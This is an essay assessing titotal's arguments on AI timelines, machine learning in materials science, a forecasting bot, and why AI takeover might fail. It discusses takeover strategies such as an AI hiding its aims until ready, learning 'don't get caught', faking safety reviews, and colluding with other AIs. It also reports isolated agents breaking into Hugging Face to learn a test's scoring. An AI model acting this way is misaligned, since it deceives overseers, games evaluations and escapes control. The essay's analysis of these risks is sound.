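The forecasters had already pushed their dates back before the critique came out. The two versions of Lifland's update gave median dates of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder. In December 2025 the forecasters released a new model, and Vasco Grilo found that it also depended heavily on the shape of the curve. Assuming plain exponential growth in the horizon as computing and algorithms improve moved the model's date for full coding automation to 2042.

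titotal was not keen to go through it all again. In January 2026 they commented that METR's exponential had held up for nearly a year and the superexponential had not. This was right about the shape, but the pace was faster than METR's long-run trend. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the recent doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. That is between the third and fifth rows of the table, and very close to the 4.5 months that the original model started from. titotal had criticised that number as a reading of what might be a temporary spurt.

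The same update moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation, and people's predictions differ widely because they disagree strongly about superexponential growth. These are nearly the same as titotal's objections. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

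### One conference in materials science

titotal's other way of judging progress uses no curves. In early 2025 they went to a conference of about 250 people on methods for simulating materials at the level of atoms and electrons, and counted. titotal, in *AI is not taking over material science (for now)*, found that roughly a quarter of the talks and a quarter of the 122 posters were about machine learning. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, came up in the talks twice, both times as a joke.

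Two well-publicised successes had turned out badly. In 2021 DeepMind used machine learning to produce a formula for the unknown term in DFT. When other researchers tried it on a wider set of compounds, the calculation did not converge on an answer for about 30% of them. A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley that drew on Google's predictions, reported making 43 new materials, but a second team reviewed the evidence and concluded that none was new. GNoME, the database of those predictions, lists 2.2 million crystals that should be stable in theory, but a chemist who knows a crystal's structure still doesn't know how to make it.

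Force potentials were the clear success. Researchers run many DFT calculations, train a model to reproduce the forces between the atoms, and then use this much faster model to simulate far more atoms for far longer. Some studies that once needed a supercomputer now run on a laptop. Three professors on a panel called machine learning revolutionary and transformative, mostly because of force potentials. The audience laughed when somebody asked whether AI was coming for their jobs.

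Scientists widely used chatbots behind the scenes, mainly to write short scripts. titotal didn't think that AI agents, which run code as well as write it, would change much. They asked readers whether a tool that could manage tens of thousands of simulations an hour would transform the field, then revealed that one already existed. The tool, AiiDA, has been free since 2020, but only a handful of the posters used it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because AiiDA carries out a plan that a scientist has already made, whereas people hope that agents will make the plan.

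titotal expected AI to remain a productivity tool "in the next decade and probably beyond". AI companies were running out of easily collected data, they wrote, and seemed to be hitting diminishing returns. They also thought it impossible for AI to get close to replacing scientists without the signs showing up first at a conference like this one. A commenter on the EA Forum replied that such signs can come very late: ten years before AI was passing professional exams, it couldn't pass a school science test. titotal answered that they simply didn't believe AI could go from having no major effect on research to automating everything within a few years.

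Titotal doesn't appear to have repeated the count, so there is no direct comparison for 2026, but the field has certainly changed. *Commentary on ten selected 2025 papers in AI for Materials Science* (2026) describes a shift from predicting single properties to general-purpose models of atoms, AI-designed materials and automated experiments. Titotal thought agents would add little, but by February 2026 they were a large enough subject for a survey by Zhang, Li and colleagues, *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026). AI4X – Accelerate's *Conference Program* (2026) lists a track on agents and language models at a June conference in Singapore, but that event was devoted to AI, so it can't be compared with titotal's quarter.

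Laboratory results are patchier. In an interview with the podcast Latent Space, published in March 2026, the chemist Heather Kulik said that AI had found a material that was four times tougher, and that her collaborators had made it. She also asks each new language model to design a ligand (a molecule that binds to a metal) with exactly 22 heavy atoms. An expert can do this in a second, but no model had yet managed it. The LessWrong post *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon* goes further than titotal did. Its author knew of no new material that had come out of GNoME.

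titotal has been caught out in the other direction too. They had accepted a study in which an AI tool greatly increased the number of materials a company's best scientists discovered, though they warned against reading too much into it. In May 2025 titotal reported that the paper had been retracted and was possibly fraudulent.

### A "superhuman" forecaster

The test of the "539" bot was quicker. In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, announced the bot, which searched the news and asked GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, for a probability. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* that it did better than experienced human forecasters. They based this on 177 questions whose answers were already known, and filtered out articles from after the event.

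titotal typed in questions of their own. The bot gave a 25% chance that Iran already had nuclear weapons, and its probability that Iran would have them sometimes fell as the deadline moved further away. It thought a 7-second 100-metre sprint by 2030 more likely than an 8-second one. Two weeks before Jimmy Carter's 100th birthday, it gave him a 35% chance of reaching it, even after titotal had told it the date and that Carter was alive. A betting site had him at 95%, and he made it.

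The bot's few odd answers were good grounds for doubting it, although they can't show how accurate it is on average. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting site Metaculus, notes that another researcher tried the bot's method on different questions and could not reproduce the result. Metaculus's best human forecasters beat the best bots in all four of its quarterly contests between July 2024 and June 2025, and were still ahead of individual bots in May 2026. The gap is closing, and simple projections suggest the bots will catch up some time between November 2026 and June 2027. titotal had suspected that such bots mostly recycle human predictions and might level off at about the accuracy of a crowd, which the next year should test.

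### Progress since 2025

On the general pace of AI, titotal's expectations have done badly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that experts had mostly underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public did worst, which somewhat weakens the case for trusting superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk, which titotal had cited in 2024. In March 2025 Todd had argued that the main drivers of progress, such as larger training runs and giving models longer to think, would keep working through 2028. They were still working in October 2026, and even Todd's own forecasts for the end of that year had already proved too low. This is hard to reconcile with the diminishing returns titotal thought they saw.

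The most direct evidence on *AI 2027* came in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) summarises the details in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the reasoning.

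In the 2025 critique, titotal declined to give dates but said they were confident that a "software-only singularity" would not work. In that scenario, AI improves itself faster and faster through better software, without needing more computing power. A doubling in the pace of progress at one company is far short of that, and the acceleration may stall. But it is the sort of early sign one would expect if titotal were wrong, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

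METR's estimate was awkward for the *AI 2027* team too. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) had put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to 75%. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that, on METR's estimate, AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of the team's August model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. The team now expects an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

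So titotal was largely right about the model but, so far, too pessimistic about progress. Being right about the model gave them no reason to expect slow progress, because a badly supported forecast can still turn out close to the truth. The surprise in November even supports one of titotal's criticisms, that the forecast's wide ranges were still too narrow, though a sceptic would have expected progress to be slower than forecast, not faster.

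Materials science may also have been a poor place to look for early signs, because somebody has to make a new material in a laboratory to test it, while a computer can quickly check whether a program works. titotal's doubts about ordinary, messy work remain unresolved, because much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Lorica points out that it's unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work.

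## Why does titotal expect AI takeover to fail, and what do they fear instead?

In 2023 titotal thought AGI was many decades away, which now looks doubtful. But most of their case against doom would still hold if AGI came sooner, because it relies more on the assumptions that AI improves in steps, without a sudden leap, and that taking over the world is hard.

Their bullseye essay of May 2023 separates two questions that the doom argument often runs together: whether an AI would want to destroy or enslave humanity, and whether it could. The answers give four cases:

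| | Doesn't want to | Wants to |
|---|---|---|
| **Can't** | Flawed tool | Warning shot |
| **Can** | Friendly superman | Human extinction |

A warning shot is a failed or limited attack that alerts people to the danger. Only the bottom right case is the end of the world.

titotal expects developers to make an AI that doesn't want to destroy humanity before anyone makes one that can, and then to use safe AIs to guard against dangerous ones. AIs that don't want to destroy humanity may be a small fraction of possible minds, but developers are trying to build one, and testing would soon rule out an AI that, for example, screamed profanities at everyone. AIs that could conquer the planet are also a small fraction of possible minds. People are general intelligences, and none of the eight billion alive can do it.

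One LessWrong reader objected that the two targets differ, because agents with all sorts of goals benefit from becoming more capable but have no comparable incentive to develop good values. titotal had partly granted this, writing that an "intelligence explosion" was more plausible than a "values explosion". So the claim about which target comes first depends on the detailed arguments.

### Would a trained AI want the world?

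titotal thinks the doom argument depends on a particular kind of AI, which they call a fanatical maximiser: one that pursues a single fixed goal to its limit at any cost. If the goal is as many paperclips as possible, every atom on Earth is useful. If it is a reasonable number of paperclips in a practical time, conquering the world is a ridiculous way to go about it.

Titotal argues that training doesn't favour fanatical AIs. Training changes an AI's internal numbers a little at a time and keeps the changes that improve its score, so it tends to find a good strategy near where it started, which may be far from the best one possible. In titotal's example, a factory AI that gets rewards for making red paint discovers that chopping off the security guard's arm produces a lot of red, and its owners delete it. Small crimes that nobody notices might increase an AI's reward, and so would total victory,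 but an AI in between, in what titotal calls "deletion valley", does enough harm to get itself destroyed and not enough to win.

They also compare two imaginary AIs, Fred the fanatic and Charlie, who has no fixed goal. When asked for the most appealing colour for a shopfront, Charlie suggests light green after a few days, while Fred takes a year to find a shade that is 2% better. If the owners then decide to retrain both to make blue paint, Charlie doesn't mind, but Fred has to rebel at once, however slim his chances, because the retraining will erase his goal.

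However, deletion valley only stops an AI that acts too early. An AI that understands the danger and waits may look just like Charlie throughout its training. titotal answers that plotting uses computing power, so the plotter loses to a rival that devotes all of its to the task. This handicap may be small if the AI can leave most of its plotting until after training. titotal also names three ways people could reward a fanatic: a dictator trains an AI on ever larger massacres, a company ignores that its AI is hacking competitors, or an altruist deliberately builds a maximiser to do good.

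More recently, titotal has argued that the likeliest bad AI is deceitful, sycophantic and lazy. They imagine a researcher who times mice in a maze and breeds the fastest, but can't see inside the maze. A mouse that squeezes through a gap in the wall beats one that learns the route, so the researcher ends up breeding cheats. An AI like this would fake a safety review, but it wouldn't attempt anything as difficult and dangerous as conquering the world. A commenter replied that in experiments, weak models had successfully supervised stronger ones, and the stronger models didn't simply copy their supervisors' mistakes. If that works at scale, training will produce fewer AIs that cheat.

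titotal had also claimed that instrumental convergence fails in the only test available, human beings. A reader was baffled, since nearly everybody wants money. titotal agreed that people use the term in two senses. In the weak sense, some things, such as money, are useful for almost any goal, which is obviously true. In the strong sense, an intelligent agent will pursue those things to the point of destroying humanity. titotal wants food and finds money useful for getting it, but has no plan to seize all the wealth on the planet and fill the universe with food. They think doom arguments often slide from the weak sense to the strong one without noticing.

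In a comment posted by May 2026, titotal added that almost none of the agents people had deployed were trying to conquer the world. This counts against the idea that every goal-directed system turns into a fanatic. It is weaker evidence about an AI that could succeed, because a weak agent has little reason to try. The comparison with humans has the same problem. Several readers pointed out that no human has ever had the option of taking the Earth apart, and that people of roughly equal strength do well to cooperate.

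In *Chaining the evil genie*, titotal disputes a common argument about instructions, in which someone tells an AI to make people happy, it does something monstrous, they forbid that, and it finds another monstrous option. titotal replies that developers can combine several restrictions, such as a deadline, a limited goal and a ban on killing, and that each makes takeover harder. Together, the rules only need to make rebellion too difficult for that particular AI, not unthinkable.

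The main objection was that a list of rules addresses only outer alignment, which means writing down a suitable goal, and not inner alignment, which means getting the AI to adopt it. titotal answered that training may instil some limits anyway. Nobody wants an AI that spends ten thousand years designing the perfect door, and if people destroy every AI that tries to kill someone, the remaining AIs might come to treat "don't kill people" as a rule. titotal admitted to being less confident here, and that caution is justified because an AI could instead learn "don't get caught", which passes the same tests.

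### How much material beats skill?

titotal's case that an AI couldn't take over starts from the observation that all people and all complex programs have flaws. Testing removes the ones that affect an AI's job and leaves the rest. Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories never hurt his chess. Conquering the world isn't what developers build AI for, so titotal expects it to be bad at it. An EA Forum reader replied that companies will want AI that can plan, manage people, break into computers and invent technology. Running a multinational corporation has a lot more in common with taking over the world than chess has with politics.

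titotal also expected the best AI to be a team of specialists under a manager that might not be very clever, in the way that a swimmer, a cyclist and a runner would beat the world's best triathlete in a relay. People could then replace a rebellious manager and lose little. So far the leading companies have mostly built general models that do many jobs themselves, though these often call on other tools.

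Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared fighting an AI far cleverer than any human to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster, where the amateur will lose regardless of the details. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal tested this by playing the chess program Stockfish 14 at full strength but with some of its pieces removed. They estimated their own rating at about 1100, against 2853 for Magnus Carlsen and 3549 for Stockfish. By the rating formula, they had less than one chance in a million of beating Stockfish on equal terms.

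| Stockfish plays without | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| a queen | lost 1 game in 10 |
| two bishops | won 2 games in 4 |
| a rook | about 50 games for one draw and one win |
| a knight | lost every game |

titotal tried to avoid disasters and swap pieces whenever possible. On the usual scale, in which a queen is worth nine points and a pawn one, titotal began the games against a queenless Stockfish ahead by 39 to 30. After both sides lost their bishops and knights, the score was 27 to 18, a proportionally bigger advantage, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook is worth five points, but it helped less than that because it sits in the corner for most of the opening while Stockfish attacks.

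These results are now dated. Stockfish chooses moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply. When it starts without a queen, it evaluates every line as lost, so it doesn't favor the lines where a weak player is most likely to make a mistake. LessWrong readers suggested that an engine built to exploit human mistakes would do much better. The team behind another chess program, Leela, has since released several such engines.

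Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a contest in which Leela played strong club players and masters, with prize money and long time limits. Leela started without a rook, ran on a home computer and played up to 12 games at once. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. According to Leela Chess Zero, a player now needs to be close to international master standard (a rating of about 2400) to break even in fast games when Leela has no queen, so titotal would have almost no chance in such games.

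titotal's general point is still true, since no chess player can win with a bare king. But their figures for how much material is enough were specific to an engine that wasn't trying to exploit them, and a hostile AI would. titotal themselves warned that the experiment says very little about the equivalent of a queen in a real conflict. Secrets, new inventions and betrayal all help the cleverer side, they wrote, while people have the world's armies and the AI's power supply, and it is "somewhat hard to outthink a missile" on its way to your server farm. As one reader pointed out, the missile is only useful if somebody knows there is a war on. A clever AI would try to hide until it was ready.

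### Who attacks first?

titotal thinks some AIs will fail to hide. In *AGI Battle Royale*, they note that an AI that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staplers are enemies, because they can't both have the universe. An AI that waits to get stronger may find that a rival has overtaken it. It could attack immediately, at terrible odds, because it is doomed either way. It could also sabotage newcomers, or join with the others against humanity and fight them afterwards, or they might all keep dragging down whichever was ahead.

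titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, turned the early attack into a small simulation. The title refers to a video-game player who charges in while his team is still planning and gets everybody killed. A thousand hostile AIs each estimate how many years of preparation they need for an 80% chance of victory. The right answer is 10. Their guesses follow a bell curve centred on 10 with a standard deviation of 2, so about two thirds fall between 8 and 12. But the first attack comes from the most overconfident AI of the thousand, typically after just under four years.

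In a second version, developers released better and better AIs over five years, and the weak early ones got a head start. The median first attack came after 1.7 years, from an AI that struck 7.6 years too soon. titotal stressed that none of these numbers were predictions.

The effect depends heavily on the number of independent guesses. Each AI in the first simulation is as likely to guess too low as too high, so the chance that none of *n* AIs attacks early is (½)ⁿ, which is one in eight for three AIs and about one in 1,000 for ten. An early attack might also succeed, and a cautious AI might wait until it is almost certain of winning. titotal replies that not every AI will be so cautious.

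titotal expects the public to react strongly. The attacks of 11 September killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades, and Chernobyl set back nuclear power despite a surprisingly low death toll. Grilo put numbers on the idea. If AI kills one person a year, and society's reaction makes each doubling of the death toll half as likely as the last, it takes about 33 doublings to reach eight billion, and the annual risk of extinction is roughly one in eight billion. That follows from the assumption, but the assumption suits accidents better than an enemy. An AI planning a takeover doesn't have to work its way up through the smaller disasters.

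In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the hope of a clear warning. They write that superintelligences don't give warning shots, so any disaster that people survive will almost certainly come from a much dumber AI. titotal agrees that warnings will come from dumber AI, but disagrees with them about whether people would draw the right lesson. *Preparing for a warning shot* takes a position in between, arguing that the old assumption that there would be no useful warnings looks weaker now, but that almost nobody is planning what to do with one.

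An EA Forum commenter made a related objection to the bullseye essay, saying that if one AI fails to destroy the world, people will build a more capable one. titotal replied that a failed attack would change the conditions for later ones. If a flawed AI killed ten million people, governments would regulate, researchers would get more money, and the next attacker would face better defences, perhaps including a thousand safe AIs of equal strength. In titotal's view, humanity wins if the difficulty of takeover grows faster than AI's capabilities.

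titotal had given odds for this in the essay. In one of its two stories, only one AI in a million is friendly at first, but only one in a billion can take over the world. There are many failed rebellions and crackdowns, and safety improves until half of all AIs are friendly. Meanwhile the chance that an AI can take over stays at one in a billion, because tighter monitoring cancels out the extra computing power.

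That last assumption carries the story. If each of *n* independent AIs has a probability *p* of being able to take over, the chance that at least one can is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each of a million AIs has a one-in-a-billion chance of being capable, the chance that at least one is capable is 0.1%. That rises to 63% if each AI's chance is one in a million, or if people build a billion AIs at the original odds. So the story only works if capable AIs stay extremely rare compared with the number that people build.

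A million copies of one model aren't independent draws, so there is a lower chance that at least one of them is capable, but if one is, they probably all are. Copies are also likely to share goals and make similar mistakes, which weakens titotal's argument about rivals and makes the simulation with three AIs more relevant than the one with a thousand.

In July 2026, hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that their main motive seemed to be learning how a test was scored. This supports titotal on two points. Flawed agents did expose themselves long before they could threaten humanity, and cheating on a test is much closer to what titotal's lazy deceiver would do than to world conquest, although breaking into another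 company takes effort. But the agents worked together, as one would expect if AIs aren't rivals.

OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot", and the Los Angeles Times reported in November that California had sued the company over it. Companies still went on building stronger models. So an incident like this can bring lawsuits and public attention without obstacles to takeover growing faster than AI's abilities. But titotal had in mind an AI that deliberately killed someone, and the break-in doesn't show how people would react to that.

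### Losing slowly

Seth Herd, the LessWrong commenter who thought the bullseye essay weakened only peripheral parts of the case for AI doom, also set out the core of that case as Herd saw it. Herd argued that something smarter than you will end up doing whatever it wants, and if it doesn't care about you, you will eventually stop being useful and die. This doesn't require the AI to be fanatical or to win quickly. Herd's example was the several other human species that once existed, all of which are now extinct.

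titotal replied that a gorilla would easily beat Einstein in a cage match. The smarter side wins in the long run, but only if it gets a long run. If Neanderthals had controlled the whole planet, known what was coming and been able to wipe out modern humans with ease, our intelligence wouldn't have saved us. titotal expected people to destroy any AI that came close to taking control. Even an AI that did win would have little reason to kill everyone if it wasn't a maximiser. Why would it bother to vaporise the uncontacted people of North Sentinel Island?

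The second answer is an argument against extinction but does little to rule out permanent subjugation. titotal also accepted that the essay was aimed mostly at claims of imminent, certain doom, and that the longer term is much harder to predict. titotal regards human extinction as an extraordinary claim that should start with a low probability and need strong evidence to raise it. Herd thinks being outcompeted is the normal result of creating something smarter than yourself, so the burden of proof falls on anyone who expects to survive.

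### Mediocre AI in charge

titotal doesn't think AI is safe. In the bullseye essay they wrote that a good outcome might come only after a great deal of death and destruction, and that safety research could help to bring it about. They consider malicious people with AI a much bigger threat than an AI acting on its own. A lazy, flattering AI might let such people down too, by assuring terrorists that they have a brilliant bioweapon when they don't. But that is a reason for comfort only while AI remains unreliable.

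The disaster in titotal's own story, *Slopworld 2035*, happens without malice or superintelligence. A corporation called Vastum buys an architecture firm and replaces 99% of its architects with a chatbot. A developer named Thom uses it to design an art deco apartment block. The bot never tells him that an idea is bad, and underpaid workers in India secretly take over when he gets frustrated. The finished building has no boiler room, overheats in summer and grows black mould. Thom still makes a bigger profit than he would have with a real architect, because Vastum's investors are covering its losses and the tenants have nowhere else to go.

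Other industries copy the model. When experts protest, the companies accuse them of protecting their jobs, and politicians who own AI shares go along with it. People let chatbots do more of their thinking. Planes crash after the air traffic controllers lose their jobs, and blackouts spread. Finally, the US military connects an AI warning system to its nuclear weapons, because the system has passed every benchmark and a chatbot has promised that nothing can go wrong. The warning system mistakes some escaped balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

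titotal thinks this is very unlikely, mainly because the public already distrusts tech companies and would revolt long before the end. They still find it likelier than the usual doom scenarios. The AI only has to be good enough to fool people, and it could be perfectly friendly and still kill them through incompetence. Better AI doesn't remove the danger either, as long as people's trust in it grows faster than its abilities.

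Some parts of this scenario have already happened. Lawyers have submitted court documents citing cases that a chatbot invented. Amazon presented its "just walk out" shops as automatic, but workers in India reviewed about 70% of the transactions. A freelance translator titotal knows is paid a lower rate to "proofread" machine translations, although fixing them takes nearly as long as translating from scratch. These examples show that companies will use AI that isn't ready if it saves money, but they fall far short of showing that a whole society would let the damage pile up.

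The story is also hard to reconcile with titotal's answer to Herd, in which people guard their control of the world and destroy any AI that threatens it. In Slopworld, people give control away one job at a time because it is cheap and the chatbot seems competent. If they would hand control to a mediocre AI, they might hand it even more readily to a good one, which could then bide its time without having to fight.
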